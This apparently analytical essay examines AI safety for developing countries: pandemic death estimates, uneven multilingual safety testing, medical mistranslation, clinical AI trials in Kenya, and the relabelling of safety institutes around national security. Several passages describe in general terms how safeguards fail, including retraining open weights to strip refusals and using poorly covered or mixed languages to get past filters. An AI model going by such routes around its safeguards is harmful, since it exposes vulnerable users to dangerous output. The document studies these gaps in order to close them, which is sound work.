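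The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson raised doubts about the estimate, which CIDRAP's *Study* summarises. Nobody knew how the virus would affect the 35 million people then living with HIV. The method also implied that death rates in rich countries would be only a third of their 1918 level, which he thought might be too optimistic. If those countries matched their 1918 death rates, their deaths would rise from about 2.5 million to 7.4 million, and the developing world's share would fall to 89%, so the main finding would still hold.

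Old records are another weakness. Official figures for Japan had suggested between 257,000 and 481,000 deaths. *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan* (Chandra, 2013) used population counts instead and found a loss of about two million people. Murray's team looked for countries with good records, but if clerks there missed deaths on a similar scale, the estimate of 62 million is too low.

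The reasons for the higher death rates in poor countries are not entirely clear, but *Major Issues and Challenges of Influenza Pandemic Preparedness in Developing Countries* suggests poor access to medical care, weak public health systems, crowded housing, malnutrition and other illnesses. Most of these would matter in a new pandemic, whether it arose naturally or someone started it with help from a chatbot. But an engineered disease might not behave like influenza. If no hospital could treat it, rich people would lose much of their advantage and deaths would be spread more evenly, though most would still occur in developing countries, where most people live.

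### Which safeguards reach the people most at risk

A safeguard against a catastrophe may not protect poor people, even if the catastrophe would hurt them most. That depends on whether the safeguard prevents the catastrophe or helps people cope once it has begun.

Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that someone uses a model to start a pandemic as deadly as the one Murray's team described. The expected number of deaths is then 62,000. If a developer halves that chance by blocking dangerous questions, it prevents 31,000 expected deaths, nearly 30,000 of them in developing countries if 96% of the deaths would have occurred there. The safeguard protects people even if they lack good hospitals, vaccines or a competent government. This is a strong reason for people in poor countries to support developers' safeguards against biological weapons, even if the developers mainly meant to protect people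 in their own countries.

Measures that begin after the outbreak, by contrast, protect people unequally. Vaccines and intensive care reach people through factories, roads and clinics, and in the COVID-19 pandemic rich countries vaccinated most of their people well before most poor countries could. The table sorts some common safeguards by what each needs to work.

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Who gains | What can defeat it |
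|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking weapons questions | The developer | Possible victims everywhere | An equally capable model without the block |
| Holding back a dangerous model | The developer | Possible victims everywhere | A competitor's release, or theft |
| Fixing software flaws | The software maker, then every user | Organisations that install the fix | Old computers, poor connections, no technical staff |
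| Warning a victim of a break-in | The developer, then the victim | Organisations that can respond | Silence from the developer, or nobody to act on the call |
| Vaccines and hospital care | Governments and health workers | People within reach of a clinic | Lack of money, staff or supplies |
| Appeals against a welfare decision | The ministry or a court | Claimants who know how to appeal | Cost, distance, no independent reviewer |

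Blocking dangerous questions protects everyone only while attackers have no good alternative. According to the United Nations panel, developers of closed models have the greatest ability to limit misuse, though even that is currently insufficient. Developers who publish their models' weights have almost none, because anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If half the would-be attackers in the pandemic example could switch to an unprotected model of equal ability, the block would prevent only half as many deaths. Attackers can also get around a filter by using a language in which it works badly, and their target can be anywhere.

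Cyber defence is a mixed case, because rapid repair of software flaws protects organisations that can keep up with the updates but can expose those that can't. In April 2026, AI developers and large technology and financial companies began a joint effort to find flaws in widely used software before criminals did. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security flaws that month, compared with roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. A clinic in a poor district gets these fixes free if it updates the browser, but if its computers are too old to run the new version, it may be worse off than before, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. The panel describes an AI model that started from publicly known flaws in Linux, the software that runs most servers, and produced reliable ways to take full control of a machine.

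The developers' safeguards also cover only part of what Abungu and colleagues fear. The safeguards address mass death from an AI out of control and warfare involving biological weapons or cyberattacks. They don't address the loss of jobs when a call centre moves to a rich country and replaces its staff with software. They also don't address a government buying AI to track its opponents, a case in which the AI works as intended. Some developers forbid such uses in their terms of service, but those terms aren't a test that a model must pass before release. The CIGI paper therefore makes a stronger case for caring about advanced AI than for the developers' current list of threats.

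However, developers could also prevent some everyday harms at the source. A company can train its image generator to refuse to undress children, which would protect children even in countries with no effective police unit for online abuse. Offenders can still retrain open models to remove this safeguard, as they can with weapons safeguards. But neither safeguard relies on local institutions, so both are valuable where those institutions are weak. By that reasoning, developers who justify their weapons safeguards by the number of poor people they protect should list this kind of everyday harm too.

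### What African governments say they want

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (July 2026), Iluobe and Selvan use the remark to introduce an analysis of what African governments say about AI. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements by ten governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026. They also read the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union.

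They distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime, from "structural" ones. Structural risks include the concentration of power in a few companies or states, the weakening of democracy, and advanced AI that pursues harmful goals. They rated each strategy, and each government's statements taken together, on tone, emphasis on development and prominence of safety. All 14 strategies scored high on development, but safety ratings varied much more.

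| Prominence of safety | In the strategy | In speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union | Kenya, South Africa, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Where governments did discuss safety, they concentrated on near-term problems such as disinformation, data privacy, bias and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of structural risks. They conclude that governments should pay more attention to these risks because decisions about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. They also argue that safety doesn't have to hold back development.

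Iluobe and Selvan's own ratings are more positive than that conclusion, with eight of the 14 strategies scoring medium or better on safety. Kenya's strategy discusses the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", the extraction of a country's data by foreign companies, and both look like structural risks by the study's definition. Ethiopia's strategy scores well while its leaders' speeches score low, so the result depends partly on which documents one reads. Iluobe and Selvan sorted the documents by judgement and don't report whether a second reader would have rated them the same way. They acknowledge that they had to leave out some material because of language. Most African countries have no AI strategy, so the governments that have one are probably more interested in AI than the rest.

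The study gives Orembo some support, since the dangers these governments raise are closer to her examples than to the developers' list. But it can't show that the governments reject the list. Cybercrime counts as proximate and rogue AI as structural, and biological weapons have no obvious place in either category. A government might also care a lot about an AI-assisted epidemic and still leave it out of a speech meant to attract investors.

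Silence can also reflect a lack of influence. A minister who can't inspect an American company's models has little reason to promise voters that she will make those models safe. Abungu and colleagues think that domestic measures would be of limited use, partly because people can get round a national ban on an online service. They recommend that countries form coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments instead. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries such as India and Brazil have more influence than most observers assume. These countries could host the data centres where companies train advanced models, or supply the workers who rate the models' answers, and they have a say in international rules. Governments that came to believe this might start talking about structural risks without changing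 their view of how serious those risks are.

We also can't infer what citizens want from their government's priorities. A finance ministry may care most about growth while a market trader cares most about her loan, and the government's speeches and strategies don't record her view. The gap is widest for surveillance, because the government may be doing it. The 2024 paper by Abungu and colleagues cites alarm about the use of AI to monitor journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda. The low safety score of Uganda's official statements is not evidence that the journalists are unconcerned.

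## Safety testing across languages and local conditions

Blocking questions about weapons can protect people in a country with no AI regulator, but most safeguards help users only if they work in the users' language and fit their circumstances. Developers test safeguards to check this, but the tests cover only the people their designers had in mind.

### How developers build a safety test

Safety testing can leave people out at every step. Testers start with a list of harms. They write prompts, which are the questions or instructions they will give the model, and choose the languages to use. Then a grader judges the answers, and the developer compares the result with a pass mark.

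*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a February 2026 report by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives the example of a standard bias test that covers age, disability, gender, nationality, appearance, race, religion, class and sexual orientation, but not caste. A model could therefore pass the test and still insult or disadvantage low-caste Indians.

Safety tests need to be adapted to local conditions as well as translated. To adapt the bias test for India, local researchers first removed or rewrote questions that made no sense there and had people check the new ones. They then machine-translated the questions into seven languages, paid human translators to correct the results and devised new ways of scoring. For Hindi, Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian civil society group, went further by bringing together social workers, journalists and members of affected communities to write or adapt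 about 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sexual crimes.

Safety tests often use another language model as the grader, because human graders are slow and expensive. But a model that reads Bengali badly will also grade it badly. Human graders from elsewhere miss things too. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes a test covering 11 cultures in which small and medium-sized models looked safe on the usual measures of toxic language, but local people judged some of their answers insensitive or harmful.

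A model can pass a safety test overall despite often giving unsafe answers in one language. Suppose a developer tests a model with 9,000 English prompts and 1,000 Swahili ones, and accepts unsafe answers to up to 1% of the total. If the model fails on 0.2% of the English prompts and 7% of the Swahili ones, it gives 88 unsafe answers, or 0.88%, and passes. The developer can avoid this by setting a pass mark for each language. It also needs to count unnecessary refusals, since a model that refused every medical question in Hausa would never give a dangerous answer to one. The right pass mark also depends on how the model is used. In 2025, Singapore paired 17 organisations using AI with 16 specialist testers, and the participants found that an error rate tolerable for a customer service chatbot could be unacceptable in a clinic.

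### Why safety training carries over unevenly

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text, much of it English. Developers then train it, again using mostly English examples, to refuse dangerous requests and handle sensitive ones with care. They rely on it to behave the same way in other languages.

Safety training in English often carries over to other languages. A model trained on plenty of French represents a French question about poison in much the same way as the English one, so the refusal it learned in English applies to both. If the model was trained on little text in a language, it represents the question less accurately and may fail to detect the danger. The software that splits text into pieces for the model adds to the problem, since it tends to break words in less common languages into short fragments that carry little meaning.

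A model can also identify a question as sensitive but lack the knowledge to answer it. More safety training won't help if the model never learned the right medical word.

Banerjee and colleagues summarise some evidence that the first problem can be fixed. Researchers identified the parts of a model most responsible for harmful answers in each language and adjusted only those, about 3% of the model's parameters. Safety improved in all ten languages they tried, and the model kept its general abilities. A university could afford to try this, but only on a model with open weights.

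Corrections made in one language can also fail to carry over to others. In another experiment, researchers changed individual facts inside a model by working in English, and the changes often didn't carry over to Hindi, Tamil or Kannada. If a regulator withdrew a medicine and a developer corrected its model this way, a Tamil speaker might still get the old advice. Commercial developers more often retrain a model or let it look things up, so the problem may be smaller in their products.

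Nobody can run every test in every language. The United Nations panel on AI says that more than 7,000 languages are spoken and estimates that over 1,000 have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. Developers have to choose which languages to test in, and they would choose different ones based on revenue than based on the number of people who would be harmed.

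### What the multilingual tests found

The main benchmark that Banerjee and colleagues describe has 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts in ten languages. English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese have plenty of digital text, Arabic, Korean and Thai have a moderate amount, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese have little. Open models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families gave far more unsafe answers in the languages with little digital text and in those with non-Latin scripts. Protection also weakened when people mixed languages in a sentence, as many Hindi speakers do every day.

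The February 2026 paper doesn't give the versions of these models or the failure rates for each language. It summarises research published in 2025, so the models are no newer than that, and it doesn't cover the leading closed models. It is good evidence about the kind of free model that a clinic or small company might have installed in 2025, but weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Government testers reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Singapore's safety institute led a joint exercise with officials from Kenya, Japan, Britain and several other members of the international network of safety institutes. They gave two open models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts dealt with privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. How well the safeguards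 worked depended on both the language and the type of harm. The testers also found that model graders and human graders didn't always agree, so the grading may account for part of any gap between languages.

Newer and larger models do better, at least in the languages that testers choose. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document it published with the model in February 2026, gives refusal rates for harmful requests by language, and they are close to the rate in English. But those languages include French and Russian, which have plenty of digital text, and Arabic and Korean, which have a moderate amount. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores in the AIR-BENCH Live tests, but those scores also cover only a few languages.

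The gap between languages in refusing harmful requests seems to have narrowed considerably for the best models in widely used languages, though a perfect score can also mean that the test has become too easy. There is too little evidence to tell whether the gap has narrowed for languages such as Tigrinya or Hausa. The United Nations panel stated in July 2026 that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text, but neither the 2024 benchmark nor the machine translation study it cited covers the models of 2026.

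### The antibiotics that became insecticide

A Digital Trends article about the safety of chatbots for people outside rich, English-speaking countries mentioned a much-repeated example from that translation study. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with several million speakers, had confused smallpox with syphilis and turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides".

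Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) report both errors in *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*. They tested Google Translate because doctors use it with patients when they have no interpreter. They don't say when they ran the translations, but a later step used a Meta model from April 2025 and they presented the results that November, so at least part of the work dates from between those months.

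The researchers translated 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used language. Half came from World Health Organization documents and half from discharge notes a Boston hospital gave patients. Two native speakers judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much harm a mistake could do, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their judgments. The doctor's check is more important because one of the native speakers worked for Lesan, a company with a competing translation tool.

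| English | Language | What the translation meant |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Tigrinya | Syphilis |
| Antibiotics | Tigrinya | Insecticide |
| Gonorrhoea | Tigrinya | Diabetes |
| Blood count | Amharic | Blood pressure |
| Gauze dressing | Amharic | Petrol cloth |
| Amoxicillin, 500 mg twice daily | Amharic | The dose, without the name of the medicine |

Google Translate consistently translated "antibiotics" into the Tigrinya word for "insecticide". In another case, it dropped a "non", so the translated instruction was to put weight on a limb that the patient needed to rest.

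Of the hospital sentences, 46.6% lost some of their meaning, compared with 38.5% of the health documents. To find many kinds of mistake, Nigatu and colleagues translated sentences into the target language and back, then deliberately included many that came back changed, so these percentages are not Google Translate's normal error rates. The Boston notes are closest to the situation of a Tigrinya-speaking immigrant leaving an American hospital, and don't represent a clinic in Ethiopia. That immigrant still belongs to the affected population, even though she lives in a rich country.

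Most patients who read that they had been given insecticide through a drip would suspect a mistake. The more likely harm is that they stop taking their tablets or trusting the hospital. A missing "non" is more dangerous because the sentence still makes sense. The doctor who ran the translation can't catch either error because they can't read the translated text.

Nigatu and colleagues tried two remedies that didn't require changing Google Translate. One was to have a language model simplify the English before translation. The other was to translate through Arabic, a related language in which only 6% of translations had been inadequate in a pilot. Translating through Arabic cut the share of high-risk errors in the Tigrinya hospital sentences by 6.8 percentage points. Neither remedy corrected the translation of "antibiotics", because the system didn't have the right Tigrinya word. The researchers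 suggest collecting correct translations of medical terms and adding them to the training data, which would cost a large company very little.

In 2023, *Error Analysis of Tigrinya* compared translation systems from Google, Microsoft and Lesan on news and other non-medical texts, and found that wrong and missing words were the most common errors.

### Conditions that a translated test misses

A model can understand a user's language and still give bad advice. Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied eight AI systems for schools, clinics, courts and farms in seven countries, using 17 interviews with developers and other experts. Language was one of six factors that shaped how people designed and used these systems, along with the institution, safety, the task, the users' demographics and the field of work.

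The United Nations panel suggests that an AI-assisted scam in East Africa might use mobile money and local languages, though it doesn't describe an actual case. A swindler could, for example, use a chatbot to write friendly Swahili messages asking strangers to return a payment they never received. A test whose fraud prompts deal only with card numbers and bank passwords won't cover this, and a grader who has never used mobile money may see only a polite request for a refund. A chatbot can also fail a victim who asks for help, for instance by telling her to call her bank when her savings are in a mobile money account.

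Medical advice depends even more on what exists nearby. When a user describes severe bleeding after childbirth, most graders would accept "go to hospital at once" as a safe answer. If the nearest hospital is a day away and there is no ambulance, she also needs to know what to do in the meantime and who to call. Similarly, an accurate diagnosis may change nothing if the clinic has no specialist to refer patients to. The panel found that AI in health had brought measurable benefits where referral routes, enough clinical staff and follow-up care already existed, and where translation was reliable.

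Graders who don't know the local setting can miss a medical emergency. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports an example from the launch of a network of research institutions in Asia, Africa and Latin America. An AI model had translated a local expression meaning that a woman's waters had broken as "thrown away water". An English-speaking grader who saw only the translation would have no reason to think of labour and might approve an answer about plumbing.

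### Clinical tools in Kenya and Rwanda

AI has also helped in clinics like these. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer at a Nairobi clinic, examined a baby and caught a sign of a heart defect. Clinical officers see patients on their own but are not doctors. Njeri says she would have missed the sign without a tool called AI Consult. She referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

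AI Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks officers' notes as they type them. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, first studied it with OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits and reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool.

A randomised trial then tested whether the tool helped patients get better. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned which of the 103 officers had the tool, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. ReachMD reports that treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But officers with the tool kept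 better notes and planned treatment better, and their patients' antibiotic costs were lower.

The tool may still help patients. If the two groups were the same size, each had only about 100 treatment failures, too few to reveal a modest improvement. According to epocrates, detecting one would take more than 100,000 patients. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the results came out in June 2026. But a developer that advertised the fall in errors as lives saved would be going beyond the evidence, because better notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients. The United Nations panel, citing a different study of Penda's tool, wrote that similar support in Kenya had "improved outcomes", but the trial didn't confirm this for the outcome patients care about most. Bilal Mateen, who sits on the panel and took part in the trial, told epocrates that turning better decisions into measurable benefit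 for patients is "much more challenging".

Years of adjustment contributed a lot to the improvement in officers' work. Penda already had digital records and an older system based on fixed rules, which couldn't cope with the variety of cases. When it introduced the first AI version in February 2024, its staff audited 100 random cases for safety. That version waited for officers to ask for help. Few did, because asking interrupted their work, as Thitu (2025) explains in *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety*. Penda's next version ran in the background, and its designers tried to limit alerts so that officers wouldn't start ignoring them. Officers remained fully responsible for each decision, and patients never saw the screen, according to ReachMD.

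The tool also worked in English, so it largely avoided the language problem. A chatbot that answered patients directly in Swahili would not have that advantage or an officer to catch its mistakes, so Penda's results don't show that it would be safe.

Rwanda's experience is closer to that case. The panel reports that health workers there responded well to an AI tool that translates between Kinyarwanda and the language the model works in. Translation was part of the design from the start, and the users were again health workers, who can question a strange answer. Their approval is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether patients did better.

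### What independent testers would need

Developers and clinics have reasons to present their own tools favourably, so patients also need someone independent to check them. *Assurance* is the usual name for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. Dias interviewed 20 people who do this work in Africa, Asia and Latin America and found that they lack staff, access, legal backing and money.

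A good test of a medical chatbot needs doctors, lawyers and people who know the community, as well as programmers and statisticians. Such people are rare everywhere. In poorer countries, many people cannot afford the training, and those who qualify often leave for better pay abroad. Bodies that certify products may not have the staff to assess AI.

Testers also need access to the model, and for closed models they usually pay the developer for each use. A Stanford team that evaluated 30 models spent $38,001 on these fees and used 19,500 hours of specialised computing time on the open ones. The fees equal about 2% of the roughly $2 million that India first set aside for AI trust and safety. Paying customers still see only a model's answers, and Dias wants developers to also give outside testers the data and documents they need. Open models are easier to inspect, but testers have to find computers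 to run them on, and only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run advanced AI.

Laws can create demand for safety testing, but they can also make it harder. Few developing countries require independent checks, so most of the demand comes from companies that have foreign customers and must comply with rules such as the EU's AI Act. Strict privacy laws can make it hard to use the local data that realistic tests need. A Kenyan research group had to use a costly method that keeps data on the devices where it is stored, although Dias thinks removing names could have protected privacy equally well for much less money. American law also bars companies from giving private messages to foreign authorities without a special agreement, even with the names removed. Governments that want to demand more from foreign developers may fear tariffs or the loss of aid.

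Public money for AI safety is far scarcer in India and Brazil than in the countries that build frontier models. Dias compares India's $2 million and Brazil's $7 million with 2025 budgets of $82 million for the American safety institute and $65 million for the British one. Britain's budget is about 94 cents per person, compared with about 0.14 cents in India. The comparison is rough because the Indian and Brazilian figures are initial allocations, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The United Nations is setting up a fund to help countries acquire AI skills, computers and data, and Dias argues it should pay for assurance too.

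Where testing models is too hard, she suggests that countries start by checking the procedures of the organisations that build or use them. This is cheaper and could show whether a hospital has anyone who reviews the chatbot's answers, but it would not reveal that a translation tool confuses antibiotics with insecticide. Nigatu and colleagues found that error by using Google's public translation tool, 1,000 sentences, two native speakers and a doctor. A health ministry could repeat their test without Google's permission, although only Google could correct the tool.

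## When AI safety is treated as national security

The British and American safety institutes have far more money than a health ministry that wants to check a translation tool. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names and instructed them to study dangers centred on national security. The United States also made competition with other countries a central concern. By then, officials and researchers had been describing AI as a threat to survival for several years, and security scholars have a theory about the effects of such descriptions.

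### The parts of a security claim

In securitisation theory, a speaker with some authority claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object, meaning the thing to be protected. An audience, such as a parliament or the officials who control a budget, accepts or rejects the claim. If the audience accepts it, the government can take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or spending that officials would not normally approve.

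Securitisation theory explains how a threat comes to get exceptional treatment, but leaves open whether the threat deserves it. Suppose a minister tells parliament that a rival state will soon have AI able to shut down the national power grid. If parliament lets her take control of the country's data centres without the usual debate, she has securitised AI. If it asks for a report by the spring instead, she has failed to securitise it, even though the danger to the grid is the same.

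Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. They found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. In the first, writers name an enemy and demand urgent action; in the second, they describe conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precautions, much as a regulator would. To tell the two apart, the researchers coded passages by theme and counted them. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times, and 10.7% of its coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.6% concerned militarisation and 20.3% regulation.

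A national security commission was always likely to write more about armies than a regulatory order does, and word counts can't show whether an audience was persuaded. The distinction is still useful because much AI policy can be justified without calling AI a threat to survival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that requiring developers to report test results is ordinary practice in aviation and medicine. Compulsory government control over every AI system above a certain capability level would probably require securitisation first.

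### On behalf of a nation or of humanity

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement concerned the safety of humanity as a whole. A year later the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, which focused on protecting the "free world", led by the United States, and presented China as the main threat. Both texts treat AI as potentially very powerful and very dangerous. A reader who accepts that premise could support an agreement to slow down, because the technology endangers everyone, or a race, because the worst outcome is for the enemy to develop powerful AI first.

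In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to speed up the development of AI with general human-level abilities. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a worst case in which a state that feared losing a race to develop such AI might attack its rival's data centres.

A government can protect foreigners while thinking only of its own citizens. If it requires developers to block help with biological weapons, or laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA, the whole world is a little safer. Even a measure aimed at a rival can have this effect. If Washington ordered American developers to guard their model weights against Chinese spies, the same security measures would keep out criminals and terrorists. Biological weapons offer a precedent, since several states gave them up for reasons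 of national security before they negotiated the treaty that bans them.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that who or what is being protected matters less than how a government frames the threat and responds to it. That seems right for dangers that cross borders, but it is less convincing for a fault that harms only foreigners, since a government acting for its own nation has no reason to look for such a fault. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also cite Sears's finding that rivalry between great powers was the main reason earlier attempts to treat a danger as a security threat to humanity failed.

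### The renamed institutes

Britain's institute began with a broad remit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described the institute's mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute planned to test for misuse, weak safeguards, loss of control and "societal impacts", which included biased answers, discrimination, privacy harms and damage to democracy.

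Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. Their international network changed its name in December.

| Body | Earlier remit | New or newly prominent | Dropped, or absent from the announcement |
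|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Misuse, weak safeguards, loss of control, societal impacts | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office; closer work with defence scientists | Bias and freedom of speech |
| American institute | Defining AI's risks and advising on how to reduce them | Tests of adversaries' AI; resisting foreign regulation; US dominance of standards | Loss of control; harm to society; "safety", except in the old name |
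| International network | Research, testing, guidance, inclusion | The science of measurement; Britain as coordinator | "Safety", except in the old name; inclusion as a stated priority |

In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The same announcement said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Of the two, only bias had been among its original testing priorities. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee ten days later that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for example through a Fairness Innovation Challenge that supports new ways to reduce discrimination. The challenge may produce good tools, but it doesn't replace testing by a government body that has early access to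 the most advanced models. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quoted a critic who feared that a whole range of harms to people and society would go unaddressed.

The security label also came to cover some everyday harms that affect individuals, such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which the criminal misuse team studies. Kyle kept loss of control on the agenda too, telling the committee that risks might come "from the models themselves". He promised to protect British citizens and "those of our allies", a narrower group than in the 2023 focus on humanity. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as equipping "governments", without specifying which ones.

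The American change went further. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is industry's main government contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and looks for hidden weaknesses in adversaries' AI. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he kept it as the standard for CAISI's tests.

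Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie wrote in an advocacy group's response, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, that the institute's core mission had continued under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Both views have some support. Testing continued, and Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would still evaluate safety measures and write guidance. But CAISI must also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which supports Carvao's view. If Kenya required American developers to test their medical chatbots in Swahili, CAISI might lobby against the rule, despite being the American body with the most relevant expertise.

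Kenya is the only African member of the international network. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work, it planned to involve countries "in all regions of the world and at all levels of development". It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement of the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, mentions public trust, jobs and growth but no plan for such broad involvement. The change is hardly securitisation, since "measurement" is a neutral word. Presumably it suited members whose governments no longer liked the word "safety". The network still shows some interest in the rest of the world. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, an account of a later meeting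 in Seoul, calls for better tests because AI now crosses borders and languages.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

When American officials treated AI as a security threat, they chose to control computing power. Chips are easier to inspect than intentions, and customs officers can stop them at a port. Export rules from October 2022 restricted the sale of the fastest chips to China. Biden's 2023 executive order then required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations).

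Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that officials were worried about weapons but never settled what counts as turning AI into one, and ended up treating the amount of computing, a proxy for the danger, as the danger itself. The amount of computing used to train a model can easily fail to reflect how dangerous it is. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If better methods later let another team reach it with a tenth as many, the second model is just as dangerous, but its 3 × 10^25 operations fall below a threshold of 10^26.

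The most ambitious of these rules was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued on 15 January 2025. It sorted countries into three tiers, allowing trusted allies to buy advanced chips with few formalities, barring countries of concern from buying them, and setting quotas for everyone else. It also covered the export of some model weights. Within four months, under President Trump, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, saying it burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the administration allowed approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, in return for a share of the revenue.

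Gupta and Reddie document that sequence well and give good examples of AI that can be dangerous without huge computers. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese-made dataset called Zhousidun can train a small program to find the radar and missile systems on American destroyers. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Tencent trained leading language models on chips that complied with the export rules.

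These cases show that a small model can be a weapon, but not that large models are safe. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power still matters. The first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest threshold for cyberattack skills was its most capable one, so some dangers seem to appear first in the most advanced systems.

Their explanation for the reversal, that vague aims let a security policy drift into a trade negotiation, is more open to doubt. The department's stated reasons fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that voters had elected a president with different priorities. He might have made the same change even if weaponisation had been precisely defined.

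The paper's argument about the Global South is its weakest. Gupta and Reddie claim that compute controls shift risk onto people there in two ways: countries that can't get chips become dependent on foreign services, and Western governments overlook the surveillance systems that already endanger people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America. They cite three works by other scholars for this and present no data of their own. The department withdrew the chip quotas so quickly that they can have done little damage, and in many poor countries the cost of data centres and electricity would have been an obstacle before any quota was. The surveillance does endanger people, but overlooking a danger is different from shifting it onto them. Camera networks need few advanced chips, so the American rules would not have prevented their spread, with or without a quota.

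Their claim that such rules ration access by wealth and alliances has better support. The US Department of Commerce later approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which can offer investment in return on a scale that Malawi cannot. The department said the deals would promote "continued American AI dominance".

Gupta and Reddie would replace the thresholds with tests of what a system can do, whatever its size, and would let independent researchers and civil society help govern them. They would have CAISI run the tests. They warn that official tests could entrench a narrow, state-centred idea of security, but they don't discuss how CAISI's testing role fits with its duty to promote American standards. Testing how well a system finds warships would also not help a family whose fingerprints the ration scanner rejects.

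### How urgency can lower the standard

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, argues that treating AI as a matter of survival makes governments less careful. If governments see China getting ahead as the greatest danger, every month of testing looks like a risk, and they can put a system that would fail an ordinary safety assessment into service as the lesser evil.

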